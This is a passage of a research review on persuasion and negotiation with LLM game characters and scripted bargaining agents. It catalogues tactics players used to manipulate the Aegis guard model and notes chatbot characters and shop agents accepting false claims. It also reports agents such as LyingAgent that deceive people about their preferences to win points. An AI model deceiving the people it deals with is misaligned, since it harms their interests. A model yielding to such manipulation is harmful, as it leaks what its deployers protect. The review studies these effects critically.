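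A character can converse fluently and still be too easy to persuade. Sezen and Sezen (2025), in *Emerging Practices in LLM-integrated Game Writing*, report that language models tend to follow a player's cues without resistance, even when the cues contradict the story. This is useful in a partner for improvised storytelling, but a character the player must win over has to be able to refuse.

*Suck Up!* uses a "trust system" as well as a language model. In the OpenAI developer forum discussion *Vampire Game Where You Convince LLM to Let You In*, a team member who gives the name Gabriel says this system let them adjust the difficulty and still left room for surprises, such as a neighbour swearing or suddenly shutting the door. The team also had to balance accuracy against speed. Correcting a reply with several model calls could take 5 to 10 seconds, whereas their version answered in one or two.

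A character built on a language model can also be very hard to persuade. In *Fabula Rasa*, a virtual-reality game, the player has to convince a medieval town of their innocence or be fed to a monster. The Hustle's *We tried an AI video game and got eaten by a monster* reports that few people who tried it at the SXSW festival succeeded.

### Who decides whether the player has succeeded?

A language model can write "Yes, come in" while the game's software still has the door locked, so the designer has to decide what counts as success. In *A Tough Sell*, Snow White consents at the moment the trust bar fills.

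The simplest way to decide whether a player has convinced a character is to take the character's word for it. *Where Winds Meet*, a free role-playing game backed by the publisher NetEase, had chatbot characters who gave players errands and became friendlier once they accepted that the errands were done. PCGamesN reported in November 2025 that players were collecting thanks and gifts for errands they had not carried out, sometimes just by saying they had. Lessard's players won undeserved trust when the program misunderstood them, whereas these characters could understand a false claim and still accept it. Customers have used the same weakness to talk shop agents into discounts.

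*Outbound Sales*, a small student project that McKee, Savage and Hemovich (2026), in *Designing Open Dialogue Systems for LLM-Based NPCs*, describe, adds a check on the character's word. The player is a telemarketer who chooses an item to sell and a customer to call. One customer is Gusty, an old sea captain. Before each of his replies, the software adds a new instruction that the player cannot see:

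- At first he suspects a prank call.
- He then realises that someone is selling something and tries to antagonise the caller.
- Something the caller says reminds him of a funny story from his time at sea, and he becomes livelier.
- He is close to a decision, worries about a scam and wants to know the price.
- He decides whether the caller was convincing enough, announces his decision and says goodbye.

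After the call, the software has the language model read the transcript and answer three questions. Did the customer agree to buy? Was the item roughly the one the player had chosen? What price did the customer accept? If any answer is negative or unclear, there is no sale.

These questions show when a player has misread a polite refusal or sold the wrong item, but they don't test whether the customer had a good reason to buy. Gusty still decides that. The instructions also make him livelier in his third reply no matter what the player has said, so a player may take credit for a change that would have happened anyway. McKee and colleagues say the system is consistent, but few people outside the project have played it.

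In another design, a hidden call to a language model scores the player's argument before the character reacts. *Modeling Conflict De-Escalation in Shakespeare through Hybrid NLP & Symbolic Approaches* (Treynor, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) presents a game in which the player tries to talk Macbeth out of violence. Software transcribes the player's speech, and OpenAI's GPT-4o checks it for one of five ways of calming a conflict, such as active listening, and one of seven lines of argument that might move Macbeth. GPT-4o also scores the argument's effectiveness from 0 to 1.

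Handwritten rules then determine how Macbeth reacts to it. They track his lasting traits, passing moods and beliefs, including whether he thinks the player is sincere. A paranoid character is slower to believe the player is sincere, and a defensive one may need more persuading than a calm one. This gives designers back some of the control they had over Perez, but the score that goes into the rules is still a language model's estimate of what should work.

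Designers can also keep the facts of the game outside the model. Bicking (2025), who made the text adventure *Intra*, argues that without such facts players learn to nudge the story until their success seems like the natural next event. *Intra* records where the player is and which doors are locked. It also rewrites what the player types as an attempt, so a player who writes that two characters start arguing has only tried to provoke an argument. In *Slice of Life*, by Treanor, Samuel and Nelson (2025), a simulation of social relationships holds the facts, and the language model puts them into words.

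Fixed facts work well for tasks such as finding keys and running errands, since the software can check whether the player has completed them. Persuasion is harder because the software has no stored fact that shows whether an argument was good. The designer has to write rules for judging arguments, as Lessard did, or have a model judge them. *EcoEcho*, a time-travel game that Sezen and Sezen discuss, limits the consequences instead. Players have to convince several characters, who steer irrelevant conversations back to the subject and eventually fall back on prepared lines. The story can reach only the endings its designers wrote.

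Stricter instructions to the model may not help much either. *Symbolically Scaffolded Play* (2025) compared tightly and loosely constrained characters in a spoken detective game and found no reliable difference in players' experience, apart from their sensitivity to technical breakdowns. With only ten players, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. A later test used a redesigned version and a language model as the judge. In that test, more structure made the character who gives the player the task more stable but the suspects less believable.

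### Three versions of Aegis

*Cracking Aegis* (Fu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the development of a game of the same name, meant to teach people about privacy. The player investigates an abandoned nuclear laboratory by impersonating its missing chief scientist, Dr Evelyn Smith. Aegis, the AI system that guards the laboratory, holds the passwords, files and surveillance footage the player needs. After players tried the game, its designers had to make Aegis more resistant.

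Each time the player writes something, GPT-4o returns guidance from a game master, a reply from the guard Aegis, and two numbers that can trigger a clue or a change of scene. In one scene, the player moves on once Aegis reveals a particular password, so the same model plays the guard and decides when the guard has given in.

In the first version, the model sometimes confused the game master's guidance with Aegis's own speech, and scenes changed at the wrong point in the story. The second version separated the two voices more clearly and allowed a scene to end only after the player had received and responded to all the scene's clues. This satisfied the three developers who tested it, but three outside players found Aegis too easy to persuade and too rude, and its vocabulary too difficult.

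Aegis probably gave in so easily because only its instructions opposed the player. *Cracking Aegis* had no trust score for the player to raise, and a model that tends to accept a player's account of events will tend to accept a false identity too. For the third version, Fu and colleagues told Aegis more firmly not to reveal sensitive information unless the player used strategy and persuasion. They also told it that many people had already posed as Dr Smith to get at the laboratory's secrets, so it should stay wary even of someone who had passed the security check. They softened its tone and simplified its language. Three more testers reported that the problems were gone, though the designers acknowledge that the difficulty still varied from one game to another.

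Fu and colleagues then recorded 22 people playing this version. Most were Chinese and between 18 and 24 years old. Two of the researchers read everything the players had written, independently labelled what each message was trying to do, and compared their labels. They ended up with twelve strategies in four categories:

| Category | Strategies | Some of the reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Direct response | Giving orders or making requests; making up an answer; claiming to have forgotten | 160 uses by 21 players: 70 orders or requests, 66 made-up answers and 24 claims to have forgotten |
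| Storytelling | Inventing personal stories; using known facts or drawing inferences from them | 77 invented stories by 19 players |
| Emotional rapport | Seeking an emotional bond; feigning vulnerability; flattery | 15 players sought a bond, 10 feigned vulnerability and 6 used flattery |
| Psychological manipulation | Threats; questioning Aegis in return; urgency; bribery | 11 players questioned Aegis in return; bribery was rare |

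Personal stories were the most common single strategy, narrowly ahead of plain orders and requests. The totals don't show when players used each strategy, but one player explained that orders became useful once Aegis had accepted the false identity, and compared this to a scam that first wins the victim's trust.

The game itself also encouraged some strategies by asking security questions that players had no way of answering, so they had to guess, evade or make up an answer. Several said they had made up answers just to see whether they would work, and three players gave 25 of the 66 made-up answers.

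The totals also do not measure how well each strategy worked. Fu and colleagues did not analyse effectiveness, because the model might respond differently to the same approach another time. A strategy may even be common because players keep repeating it after it fails.

### Learning the character or learning to persuade

Records of play are valuable because players choose what to say. LabLabLab used its logs to find moves that its designers had not thought of and added them to the games. This made the characters more responsive, but it also made popular tactics more likely to succeed. The 13,000 plays may have come from fewer than 13,000 people, since anyone who failed could start again.

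Players also do much besides trying to persuade. *Playing with Persiflage* (Cheng and Graham, 2019) tested a murder mystery with five groups of three. In each group, two players questioned the villagers, who were all voiced by the third participant from another room, so no program could misunderstand the players. On average, 44 per cent of the players' remarks advanced the story, compared with 86 per cent of the villagers' remarks. The players spent much of the rest of their time joking and planning. Some of the odd behaviour in game logs is therefore probably the players' own choice. One fan of *A Tough Sell* enjoyed making Snow White distrust the queen as much as winning her over, so even a disastrous remark may have been what the player intended.

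Good games also reward people for learning how the program works. The game writer Emily Short argues in *Conversation as Gameplay (Talk)* that players need rules they can learn and manipulate in order to make plans and carry them out. A visible trust bar helps by showing the effect of each remark. But a player who discovers that sympathy always earns a point with Snow White has learned a rule that may not hold for anyone else. Hiding the rules also has a drawback. Bicking admits to not knowing what it would mean to be good at a game like *Intra*, which makes it difficult to say what practice would improve.

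The absence of real consequences affects choices too. During *Cracking Aegis*, players received an urgent phishing email, a fake message meant to trick people into giving access or information, and had to decide whether to click its link. Fourteen of the 22 clicked. Some blamed urgency or curiosity and said they would be more careful in future, but two said they had found the message suspicious and clicked because it was part of the game. All fourteen clicks look the same in the log, so the players who were fooled can be distinguished from those who were playing along only through the interviews.

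## Laboratory bargaining between people and scripted agents

Bargaining experiments make players' goals clearer. The researcher gives each participant a list of point values and offers a better chance of a prize for more points. The researcher also controls how the agent behaves, so two groups can face agents that differ in only one respect. Much of this research has used IAGO (Interactive Arbitration Guide Online), a web platform that Johnathan Mell and Jonathan Gratch built at the University of Southern California.

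### A platform designed for people

Researchers already had platforms on which programs bargained with each other, including GENIUS, which had hosted competitions for several years. Programs can exchange thousands of offers quickly, and each offer usually settles every item at once. In *IAGO*, Mell and Gratch explain why this format does not suit people. Human negotiators tend to discuss a few items at a time, rarely make a complete offer until late, and treat early agreements as provisional, but GENIUS had no partial or provisional offers. People also say which items they prefer without giving numbers, and they show pleasure or annoyance at what they hear.

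On IAGO, a person makes offers by moving items on a board and can leave some of them undecided. One menu provides statements and questions about preferences, such as "Do you like the shipments of spices best?", and another has set phrases, such as a request that the agent make an offer. The person can also click a button to send an emotional expression. The agent replies with text, offers and emoticons, and its portrait smiles or frowns to match. The software can register anger only if the person sends it, because it does not read the person's face.

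Either side can go back on an earlier agreement until both formally accept a complete division. The agent's designer writes rules for responding to each kind of event, including silence and signs that the person is preparing an offer. The designer also has to plan the agent's timing, because a person cannot read dozens of offers a second.

### Polite and rude, open and guarded

Mell and Gratch, in *Grumpy & Pinocchio*, built four agents to test whether familiar findings about human negotiators also hold when one side is a program. They varied the agents' manner and their willingness to reveal preferences:

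| | Answers direct questions about its preferences | Reveals a preference only in exchange for one |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | Pinocchio | Merlin |
| Rude | Grumpy | Rumple |

A polite agent turned down an offer with an apology, while a rude one just said "That's not fair." Polite agents looked sad at poor offers and smiled at good ones. Rude agents showed anger at poor offers and no emotion at good ones. All four agents followed the same rules for making and accepting offers, never lied, and treated whatever the person told them as true.

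To work out what the person wanted, the agent started with all 24 ways of ranking four items and crossed out those that contradicted the person's statements. If no ranking survived, it discarded old statements until one did and pointed out the contradiction. It then assumed that the true ranking was the remaining one most profitable for itself. Its offers added one of the person's supposed favourites to their side and one of its own to its side. An offer passed the agent's test if the agent gained something and the person's estimated gain exceeded its own by less than 4 points, so an offer worth 7 points to the agent and 10 to the person would pass. The agent accepted the offer if the whole board also passed this test.

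Mell and Gratch recruited 196 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to negotiate with an agent. Each person had ten minutes to agree with the agent on how to divide five units each of spices, bananas, gold and iron. A unit was worth 4, 3, 2 or 1 points to the person, in that order, and 1, 2, 3 or 4 to the agent. Each side got 35 points if it took all of its two most valuable goods, and 15 if it took all of the other two. If they failed to agree, each got 4 points. Participants received a lottery ticket for every point they earned.

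Pairs that included a guarded agent earned fewer joint points (d = 0.35, a difference of about a third of the typical spread between individual results). Negotiations with guarded agents ran out of time more often, and both sides lost points as a result. Yet people sent these agents more messages (d = 0.52) and more emotional expressions, so frequent communication was a poor sign of progress. The design explains some of the extra messages, since people had to state a preference to learn one, but people also sent more messages of other kinds. Mell and Gratch conclude that Rumple increased the joint total, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that guarded agents reduced it.

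Rude agents did better against their human opponents than polite ones did (d = 0.42), which fits earlier findings that aggression can win concessions from people. Only Pinocchio finished behind its opponents on average. But the agents together won just 30 of the 196 negotiations, lost 26 and tied 140, so the advantage of rudeness came from a minority of the negotiations.

### Agents that won points and agents that people liked

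IAGO also let other researchers test their own ideas about bargaining with people. *Results of the First Annual Human-Agent League of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2018) reports on a 2017 contest between five agents, with Pinocchio as the baseline. The designers had Pinocchio's source code but did not know the exact bargaining task in advance. The organisers recruited about 25 people for each agent, and each person negotiated once, for up to ten minutes. Both sides valued the same group of six items most, but they valued two groups of three items differently and could trade between them.

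| Agent | Strategy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio | Asks about preferences, makes fair partial offers and shows only positive emotions | Best liked |
| LyingAgent | Is friendly, but pretends to want the same items as the person | Most points, 9.64 more than Pinocchio |
| Cena | Demands 90 per cent of the value, concedes slowly and uses tough talk and negative emotions | Second in points, 6.86 more than Pinocchio |
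| Wotan | Starts with a high demand but concedes further and faster than Cena | Best-liked entrant, 1.18 below Pinocchio on a 7-point scale |
| Elphaba | Shows positive or negative emotions depending on how consistent the person's statements are | Second-best-liked entrant, 1.47 below Pinocchio |
| Murphy | Makes pessimistic assumptions about the person's preferences and tells occasional jokes | Outside the top two entrants in both categories |

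LyingAgent first found out what the person valued, then used a version of Ben's bluff about the lamps. The deals were often close to a 70–30 split in the agent's favour, but people could not see this because they did not know its real values.

To measure liking, the organisers asked people how satisfied they were with the agreement, how much they liked the opponent and whether they would negotiate with it again. An agent that takes a large share leaves the person less to be satisfied with, so the first question itself tends to lower the liking scores of agents that win more points. People rated Cena and Wotan lower when those agents took a larger share. For LyingAgent the trend was slightly positive, but too weak to distinguish from chance. The organisers had usable data from only about 21 people for this agent, and their ratings varied widely.

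LyingAgent depended on people revealing their preferences. When it made many offers, it did well with people who had revealed a lot and much worse with those who had not. This pattern is only suggestive because there were so few people, but it fits how the lie works, since the agent cannot convincingly pretend to share someone's preferences without information about them.

It is less clear why people liked Wotan. Mell and colleagues credit its use of emotion to build rapport, but they also describe its text and emotions as neutral. Its quicker concessions could explain the ratings just as well. People met each agent only once, so a reputation for lying could not hurt an agent later. The organisers planned repeated negotiations for later contests, where they thought aggression and lying might backfire.

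### Hints that helped without being understood

Pinocchio learned about people's preferences only from what they said, but offers can also reveal them. A negotiator who keeps all the apples and gives away the bananas probably prefers apples. *The Impact of Implicit Information Exchange in Human-agent Negotiations* (Johnson and Gratch, 2020) tested what happens when an agent sends such hints and when it pays attention to the person's.

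They analysed 232 negotiations in which an American participant played a job applicant and the agent played a human resources manager. The two had seven minutes to agree on one of ten levels for each of four issues. Moving an issue up one level gave the applicant points and took points from the manager:

| Effect of moving up one level | Salary | Bonuses | Stock options | Vacation days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
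| Applicant's points | +5 | +3 | +2 | +1 |
| Manager's points | −5 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

On salary and stock options, one side lost whatever the other gained. But raising bonuses one level and lowering vacation one level gave each side 2 more points.

The experiment had four versions of the agent. Half of the participants faced one that hinted at its priorities by conceding most on the issues it valued least. For example, offering levels 4, 9, 7 and 6 on the four issues suggests that the manager cares most about salary and least about bonuses. The other participants faced an agent that kept the levels as even as it could, such as 5, 6, 6 and 5. Within each half, the agent learned about the applicant's priorities either from the applicant's statements alone or also from how much of each issue the applicant claimed. When it had no evidence of how the applicant ranked two issues, it assumed that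 the applicant ranked them as it did, so it started with the same fixed-pie bias as many people.

Paying attention to offers gave the agent a more accurate picture of the applicant's priorities, but applicants did not benefit in the same way from the agent's hints. Afterwards, 190 of them ranked the manager's priorities, and Johnson and Gratch report that those who had received hints were less accurate. The statistical evidence for this is doubtful because at least one of the published figures must be wrong. Johnson and Gratch give a p-value of 0.002, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference, but the test statistic printed beside it (F = 1.458) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.23. People rated the hinting agent's offers as less realistic, at 4.52 against 5.01 on a 7-point scale, which suggests the offers puzzled them. But they felt they understood the manager's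 goals equally well in every condition.

The hints nevertheless led to better deals. The two sides together averaged 106.2 points with hints and 102.3 without, and applicants alone averaged 40.8 and 36.3. This is probably because an offer with generous bonuses and few vacation days already contains the profitable trade, so an applicant can respond to it without working out why the manager proposed it.

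Making the agent better at understanding the applicant did less to improve the deals. Learning from the applicant's offers raised the joint total only when the agent's own offers were uninformative. The agent that gave hints and ignored those it received produced the highest total. But the applicants who scored the most points were the least satisfied with the outcome, rating it 4.98 out of 7, compared with 5.65 among those who faced the same agent without hints.

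People could be satisfied with a poor deal after negotiating with LyingAgent, and the hinting manager left them less satisfied even though their deal was good. Satisfaction is therefore a weak measure of how well a negotiator has done, at least when that negotiator cannot see the other side's values. Johnson and Gratch caution that seven minutes may have been too short for people to understand the hints. The confusion may also not occur everywhere, since earlier cross-cultural negotiation research suggests that Americans rely more on direct statements than people in some other countries.

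### What people will let an agent do for them

In the league, researchers decided whether their agents would lie. In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) asked ordinary people what they would allow an agent to do on their behalf. This question has become practical now that people can have language models bargain for them.

Participants rated 17 tactics from 1 ("I would never authorize this") to 7. Ten of these formed a deception score: three kinds of misrepresentation, three ways of withholding information, and four manipulative uses of anger, disgust or disappointment. In the first study, participants were more willing to authorize withholding information (average 5.09) than misrepresentation (3.69). Someone can therefore get a fairly high deception score by approving of withholding information while rejecting misrepresentation.

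In that study, 741 people imagined negotiating for something important, such as a car or a house. Those who imagined programming an agent accepted more deception than those who imagined negotiating in person (4.17 versus 3.86). Accepting deception correlated weakly with negotiating experience (r = 0.16), but only among those who imagined negotiating for themselves, so beginners were more willing to let an agent deceive for them than to do it themselves.

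This contrasts with earlier experiments by Celso de Melo and colleagues, in which people who programmed an agent treated others more fairly than people who dealt with them directly. Those who programmed an agent had to specify a response to every possible offer. Mell and colleagues suggest that this made fairness more prominent, whereas approving a general tactic is easier to rationalise.

The second study asked 173 people how pleasant their past negotiations had been, because the researchers suspected that bad experiences explained why experienced negotiators accepted more deception. Experienced negotiators reported more pleasant negotiations than beginners did, but among people with similar amounts of experience, those whose negotiations had been less pleasant accepted more deception. The difference between programming an agent and negotiating in person was in the same direction as before,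 but in this smaller sample it could have been due to chance.

These two studies could show only that experience and attitudes are correlated. In the third, the researchers created the experience themselves. They had 190 people complete the questionnaire as instructions for their own agent, bargain for ten minutes with what they believed was another participant's agent, and then complete the questionnaire again.

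Some people met Pinocchio or Grumpy, both of which made fair offers. Others met one of two new agents, the polite Cheshire or the rude RedQueen, which began by demanding nearly everything and gave ground slowly. All four agents answered questions honestly. The average deception scores moved in opposite directions:

| Agent that people met | Before bargaining | After bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Fair (80 people) | 4.30 | 3.99 |
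| Tough (110 people) | 4.10 | 4.32 |

Participants' willingness to deceive fell significantly after they negotiated with a fair agent (p = 0.03). It rose after a tough one, but not significantly (p = 0.16). The difference between the two changes was significant (p = 0.02). Mell and colleagues emphasise that participants became "more vicious, not less", but the evidence is stronger that a fair opponent made people less willing to deceive. Chance may have exaggerated the effect, because the group that met fair agents happened to start with a higher score and might have drifted back towards the average anyway. But that drift alone would not have taken the group's score below the other group's.

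The agents' manner had no reliable effect on these scores or on the points either side earned, which casts doubt on the earlier finding that rude agents beat polite ones. Toughness did affect points, with tough agents averaging 36.6 and fair ones 32.0. Across the two experiments, the evidence that a tough opening demand wins points is stronger than the evidence that a rude tone does.

All three studies measured what people said they would authorise. Programming an agent was only a pretext in the third study, so it is unclear how many people would keep the same instructions if they saw their agent lie to someone.

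### What a menu leaves out

Menus make these comparisons possible. The researchers could make Pinocchio and Grumpy convey the same information in different tones. In *A Tough Sell*, a misread remark could win Snow White's trust by accident, but an IAGO agent receives the exact statement a person selects. The platform can also check each statement against the person's assigned values, so researchers can count lies about preferences. In a spoken conversation, someone would first have to interpret every hint and half-truth.

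But people can do only what the designers anticipated. They cannot plead hardship in their own words or add a new item to the negotiation. The menu may also help them more than a real conversation would. Many inexperienced negotiators never think to ask what the other side wants, and a list of ready-made questions about preferences prompts them to do so. Results from IAGO may therefore overestimate how much information beginners would exchange without a menu.

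Gratch and colleagues built a Wizard of Oz negotiator that people could speak to freely. They compared 37 people who bargained with this character with pairs of people who did the same task face to face. The task was to divide three crates of records, two lamps and a painting. The painting was worth nothing to people in the participant's role, yet they ended up with it in 83 per cent of the human pairs and 53 per cent of the negotiations with the character. Human pairs also divided the objects equally by number more often (73 per cent against 22 per cent), even though the objects had different values.

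One participant rejected the most efficient deal because it gave one side two things and the other side four. Such objections came from a mistaken idea of fairness, and participants could not have expressed them through IAGO's preference statements, which only compare items. The hidden operators had a prepared reply that directed people who insisted on an equal number of objects to focus on value instead. This prompting may help to explain why both sides earned more in negotiations with the character than in human pairs. It does not seem to have made the conversation less pleasant, since people rated their rapport with the character about as highly as human pairs rated theirs (5.23 and 5.25).

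A more lifelike character also influences people in ways unrelated to its offers. *The Effect of Appearance of Virtual Agents in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Türkgeldi, Özden and Aydoğan, 2022) tested whether a famous face and voice would change how people bargain. Each of 67 participants planned a shared holiday with two avatars that followed the same strategy. One copied a celebrity the participant had chosen from a list of six, and the other was a stranger of the same gender.

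Among the 60 people who reached agreement both times, the average score on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.56 with the celebrity and 0.58 with the stranger, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 29 who said they liked their celebrity scored 0.55 and 0.58, a difference that was just statistically significant (p = 0.049). Türkgeldi and colleagues suggest that designers might benefit from making an agent look like a celebrity the user likes, but the evidence is thin because it comes from one small subgroup and one of several comparisons. The agent's own score did not rise, so any extra concession lowered the person's score without measurably helping the agent. The agent averaged more than 0.8 with either face, well ahead of its human opponents.

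More recent work has replaced IAGO's emotion buttons with a camera. In *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Keskin, Buzcu and colleagues, 2026), 66 students bargained aloud with Nao, a small humanoid robot, over a shared holiday. Software estimated from each student's face how pleasant and how intense their emotions were. The robot was more likely to hold its position if these estimates rose overall and more likely to concede if they fell. Each student negotiated with the robot twice, once when it used a fixed face-reading model and once when it used a model that had adapted to that student during a practice session and kept adapting.

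With the adaptive model, students conceded more, and the robot's score was 0.022 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.004 to 0.040). The students' own scores did not change significantly. In each student's first negotiation alone, the effects were smaller and could have been zero. Keskin and colleagues had no independent record of what the students felt, so the robot's small advantage does not show that the adaptive model was any better at detecting emotions from their faces.

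The result gives some support to the idea that emotional signals can influence bargaining. People using IAGO choose whether to show that an offer pleases them, and they can bluff, but in front of a camera they may reveal their pleasure without meaning to. The robot may then hold out for more.

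## Does practice with a virtual counterpart teach people to negotiate?

People who practised with Doctor Perez did better after coaching, but they may only have learned how to handle him. To find out whether practice teaches anything more general, researchers have to test people on something other than the program they used. In 2007 a team ran such a test of BiLAT (short for "bilateral negotiation"), a later trainer from the same institute.

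### Preparation, meeting and review

In *BiLAT* (Kim, Hill and colleagues, 2009), the trainee plays an army officer who has to solve local problems in an Iraqi town by meeting the residents one at a time. In one scenario, the doctors at a hospital feel unsafe and get no help from the police. The officer can first visit Aziz, who runs the hospital, or Na'eema, a doctor who works for him. If the meeting with Aziz goes well, he reveals that part of the problem lies with the police chief, whom the officer must see next.

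Before each meeting, the trainee reads reports, consults simulated sources and fills in a worksheet, which determines what the trainee can do later. Only an officer who has noted that a character enjoys fine tea, for instance, can bring some as a gift. In the meeting, the trainee picks from a menu of about 30 actions, plus about 30 more after thorough preparation. Both sets include bad choices. Talking about religion, for example, gets a frank opinion from one secular character and a troubled response from a devout one.

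Whether the character will bargain depends largely on its trust in the officer and on the officer's manners. If the officer turns to business before the small talk is over, the character becomes frustrated and then angry. Once bargaining starts, the two sides exchange offers on a separate screen. The designers wanted trainees to look for the interest behind a demand. For example, if the officer wants a safer town and the other side refuses to send out patrols, joint patrols may also make the town safer.

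A coach comments in text during the meeting, and an automated tutor reviews it afterwards. The tutor starts with the most damaging action and groups it with others related to the same lesson. It replays those moments and asks multiple-choice questions about them, such as why a remark may have given offence. After two wrong answers, it gives the correct one. The trainee then returns to the same character or prepares for the next.

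As with Perez, the lessons include the designers' judgements. In one sample meeting, Aziz is annoyed that the officer spoke to Na'eema first and complains about "the hysterics of one of my doctors". Kim and colleagues treat the officer's decision to visit her first as a cultural error.

### What 31 soldiers learned

In *Cultural Awareness and Negotiation Skills Training*, Durlach, Wansbury and Wilkinson tested BiLAT with 31 soldiers at Fort Drum, New York, in December 2007. They measured learning with a situational judgement test, in which people read about a situation and rate possible responses. In one item, a major is about to meet an Iraqi leader for the first time and hopes to learn about a suspected insurgent group. The soldier rates several pieces of advice from 0 (poor) to 10 (good), such as being ready to pressure the leader if he does not provide the information at once.

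Such questions have no objectively correct answers, so the researchers compared each soldier's ratings with the average ratings of four experts. The score is a correlation, which runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. It depends only on the pattern of the ratings, so a soldier who rated every statement two points higher than the experts would still score 1. The final test had nine situations, chosen partly because the experts agreed about them. This made the scoring more consistent but left out questions on which good negotiators differ.

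Each soldier attended a briefing of about an hour, played one scenario with a partner for 90 minutes and then played another alone for about as long. The average score rose from 0.62 before training to 0.76 afterwards. Soldiers who had never negotiated in another culture improved significantly, whether or not they were officers. Soldiers with such experience started with higher scores and did not improve significantly. By the end, the groups no longer differed reliably. Three hours of play may have taught beginners what their more experienced colleagues already knew. The test was also short and may have missed further improvement among the highest scorers.

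The experiment had no control group. The soldiers took the same test twice, after a briefing that explained what the game was meant to teach, and the staff advised some who got stuck. Any of these could have raised the scores. Kim and colleagues accept that they cannot credit the gains to BiLAT alone. Durlach and colleagues nevertheless conclude that such a game can train soldiers effectively, but the experiment's design does not support that conclusion. A second group that heard the briefing and took both tests, but did something else in between, would have shown how much the game added.

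Records from the second scenario are also ambiguous. A character called Ali trusted the soldiers more at the end of their last meeting than at the end of their first (12.8 against 10.3, on a scale from −5 to 15), but they may have learned only what Ali liked. Only 15 of the 31 soldiers obtained both agreements they needed from him, and only one soldier went on to obtain both from the next character. Soldiers who achieved more in the game also tended to score higher on the judgement test, both before and after training. This suggests that the game and the test draw on some of the same knowledge, but it does not show that practice at one improved performance on the other.

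### From better questions to better deals

In 2012, researchers in Delft tested a virtual-reality negotiation trainer on 42 people, split into a control group with no training, a group with one session and a group with repeated sessions. Training improved how well people explored the other side's wishes in a virtual conversation and how well they analysed a film of two actors negotiating. The evidence that it improved the value of their final bids was only marginal, and this effect appeared only after a statistical adjustment for the influence of having to reflect on the film.

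The researchers suggested that people might need other help, such as direct instruction, to turn what they learn in conversation into a good offer. Ana, the dealer in the earlier example, could ask Ben good questions, learn that he prefers clocks, and still propose two of each.

A later Delft study, *Simulated thoughts in virtual reality for negotiation training enhance self-efficacy and knowledge*, had 48 participants, some of whom waited while the others trained. During the exercise, trainees received simulated thoughts, presented as if they were their own. Training increased their knowledge of negotiation and their confidence, and both gains remained after several weeks. Adding encouraging statements to the thoughts raised confidence further. These results suggest that people remember the lessons, but gains in knowledge and confidence don't establish that they negotiate better deals.

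Lin, Gal and colleagues (2012), in *Training with Automated Agents Improves People's Behavior in Negotiation and Coordination Tasks*, measured the deals themselves. Their 269 negotiators, mostly computer science students, played an employer or a job candidate settling a contract, or Britain or Zimbabwe discussing a fund linked to a tobacco treaty. Some had no practice. Others first bargained with a person, bargained with an automated agent, or programmed an agent to bargain for them. Everyone then negotiated with the same test agent, which was not the one used for practice. Nobody knew in advance whether the other side was a person or a program. The average scores in this final negotiation were:

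| Role | No practice | Practice with a person | Programming an agent | Practice with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | 432 | 449 | 467 | 469 |
| Job candidate | 321 | 384 | 392 | 433 |
| Britain | 335 | 366 | 423 | 301 |
| Zimbabwe | −320 | −269 | Not tested | −45 |

Lin and colleagues report that practice with an agent significantly improved results in every role except Britain's. Their p-values match the published averages only if they used one-sided tests, which check only for improvement. With the more common two-sided test, the p-value for the employers' gain would be about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The gains for job candidates and for Zimbabwe are significant with either test.

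The study provides much weaker support for the claim that agents train people better than humans do. Most of the differences between training methods were not significant when Lin and colleagues compared them directly. Everyone who practised had also already used the final test's score sheet and bargaining procedure, which were new to the control group, so some of the benefit of practice may come from familiarity with the task. They also do not report assigning the negotiators to groups at random.

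Lin and colleagues suspect that people playing Britain scored lower because practice with the agent led them to concede faster than they should have. Britain gained 12 points for every round that passed without an agreement, while the employer lost 6, the job candidate 8 and Zimbabwe 16. The roles that lost most from delay also gained most from practice. This may be because people learned to settle sooner, which helps only a party that loses points from delay.

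### Conflict practice with a language model

*Rehearsal* (Shaikh, Chai and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to let people practise arguments in their own words, such as one between a shop employee and an angry customer. It draws on a theory of conflict that distinguishes appeals to interests, rights and power. A manager in a dispute over a missed deadline could ask what is making the work difficult (interests), cite company policy (rights) or threaten to fire the employee (power). According to the theory, people should rely on interests where possible, because they tend to answer a threat with another threat. Rehearsal uses an extended version of the theory with eight strategies, including proposals and concessions.

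On each turn, GPT-4 first classifies the user's message as one of the eight strategies. It then chooses a strategy for the simulated opponent and writes a reply that fits it. It also rates how likely the exchange is to escalate, from 1 (most likely) to 5 (least likely). The rating starts at 1, and the software includes earlier ratings in later requests to GPT-4 so that the opponent's attitude does not change abruptly between messages.

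Shaikh and colleagues tested versions of the system with parts of this process removed. Without the ratings, the opponent became agreeable too soon, even if the user had offered nothing, much like the early versions of Aegis. With the ratings but no choice of strategy, the opponent stayed angry however well the user behaved. Two of the researchers, who did not know which version had written each reply, judged the full system the most believable. The opponent still tended to sound scripted. For example, replies that appealed to rights often used words such as "rights" or "fairness".

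After each message, Rehearsal also suggests alternatives that use other strategies and lets the user preview how the opponent would respond to them. It prompts the user to identify the opponent's strategy before revealing it.

In the trial, 40 people watched a four-minute video about the theory and received a written summary. Half of them then practised with Rehearsal. Afterwards everyone argued online with a researcher who played the other party in a new scenario and did not know who had practised. Each side sent ten messages. People who had practised appealed to interests twice as often as the others (3.0 times against 1.5) and made more proposals (2.9 against 1.5). They used threats and other power tactics about a third as often (1.0 against 2.9). They did not do significantly better on a quiz about the theory, so practice seems to have changed their behaviour more than their knowledge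 of the theory.

This was a harder test than BiLAT's, because people had to find their own words and respond to a live opponent. But the researcher followed the same theory as the software, retaliating against threats and giving way after repeated cooperation. The trial also counted recommended strategies and did not measure whether anyone got a better settlement, and a person can propose a compromise politely while giving away far too much. The trained group had extra activities as well as feedback, so the comparison cannot show whether the simulated argument, the suggestions or more time with the material made the difference.

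### Practice with and without feedback

Two larger randomised trials separate the effects of practice from those of feedback, but one teaches counselling and the other empathic conversation, not bargaining. In both, unwelcome or poorly judged advice counts as a fault. A negotiator also needs to listen, but eventually has to make a proposal.

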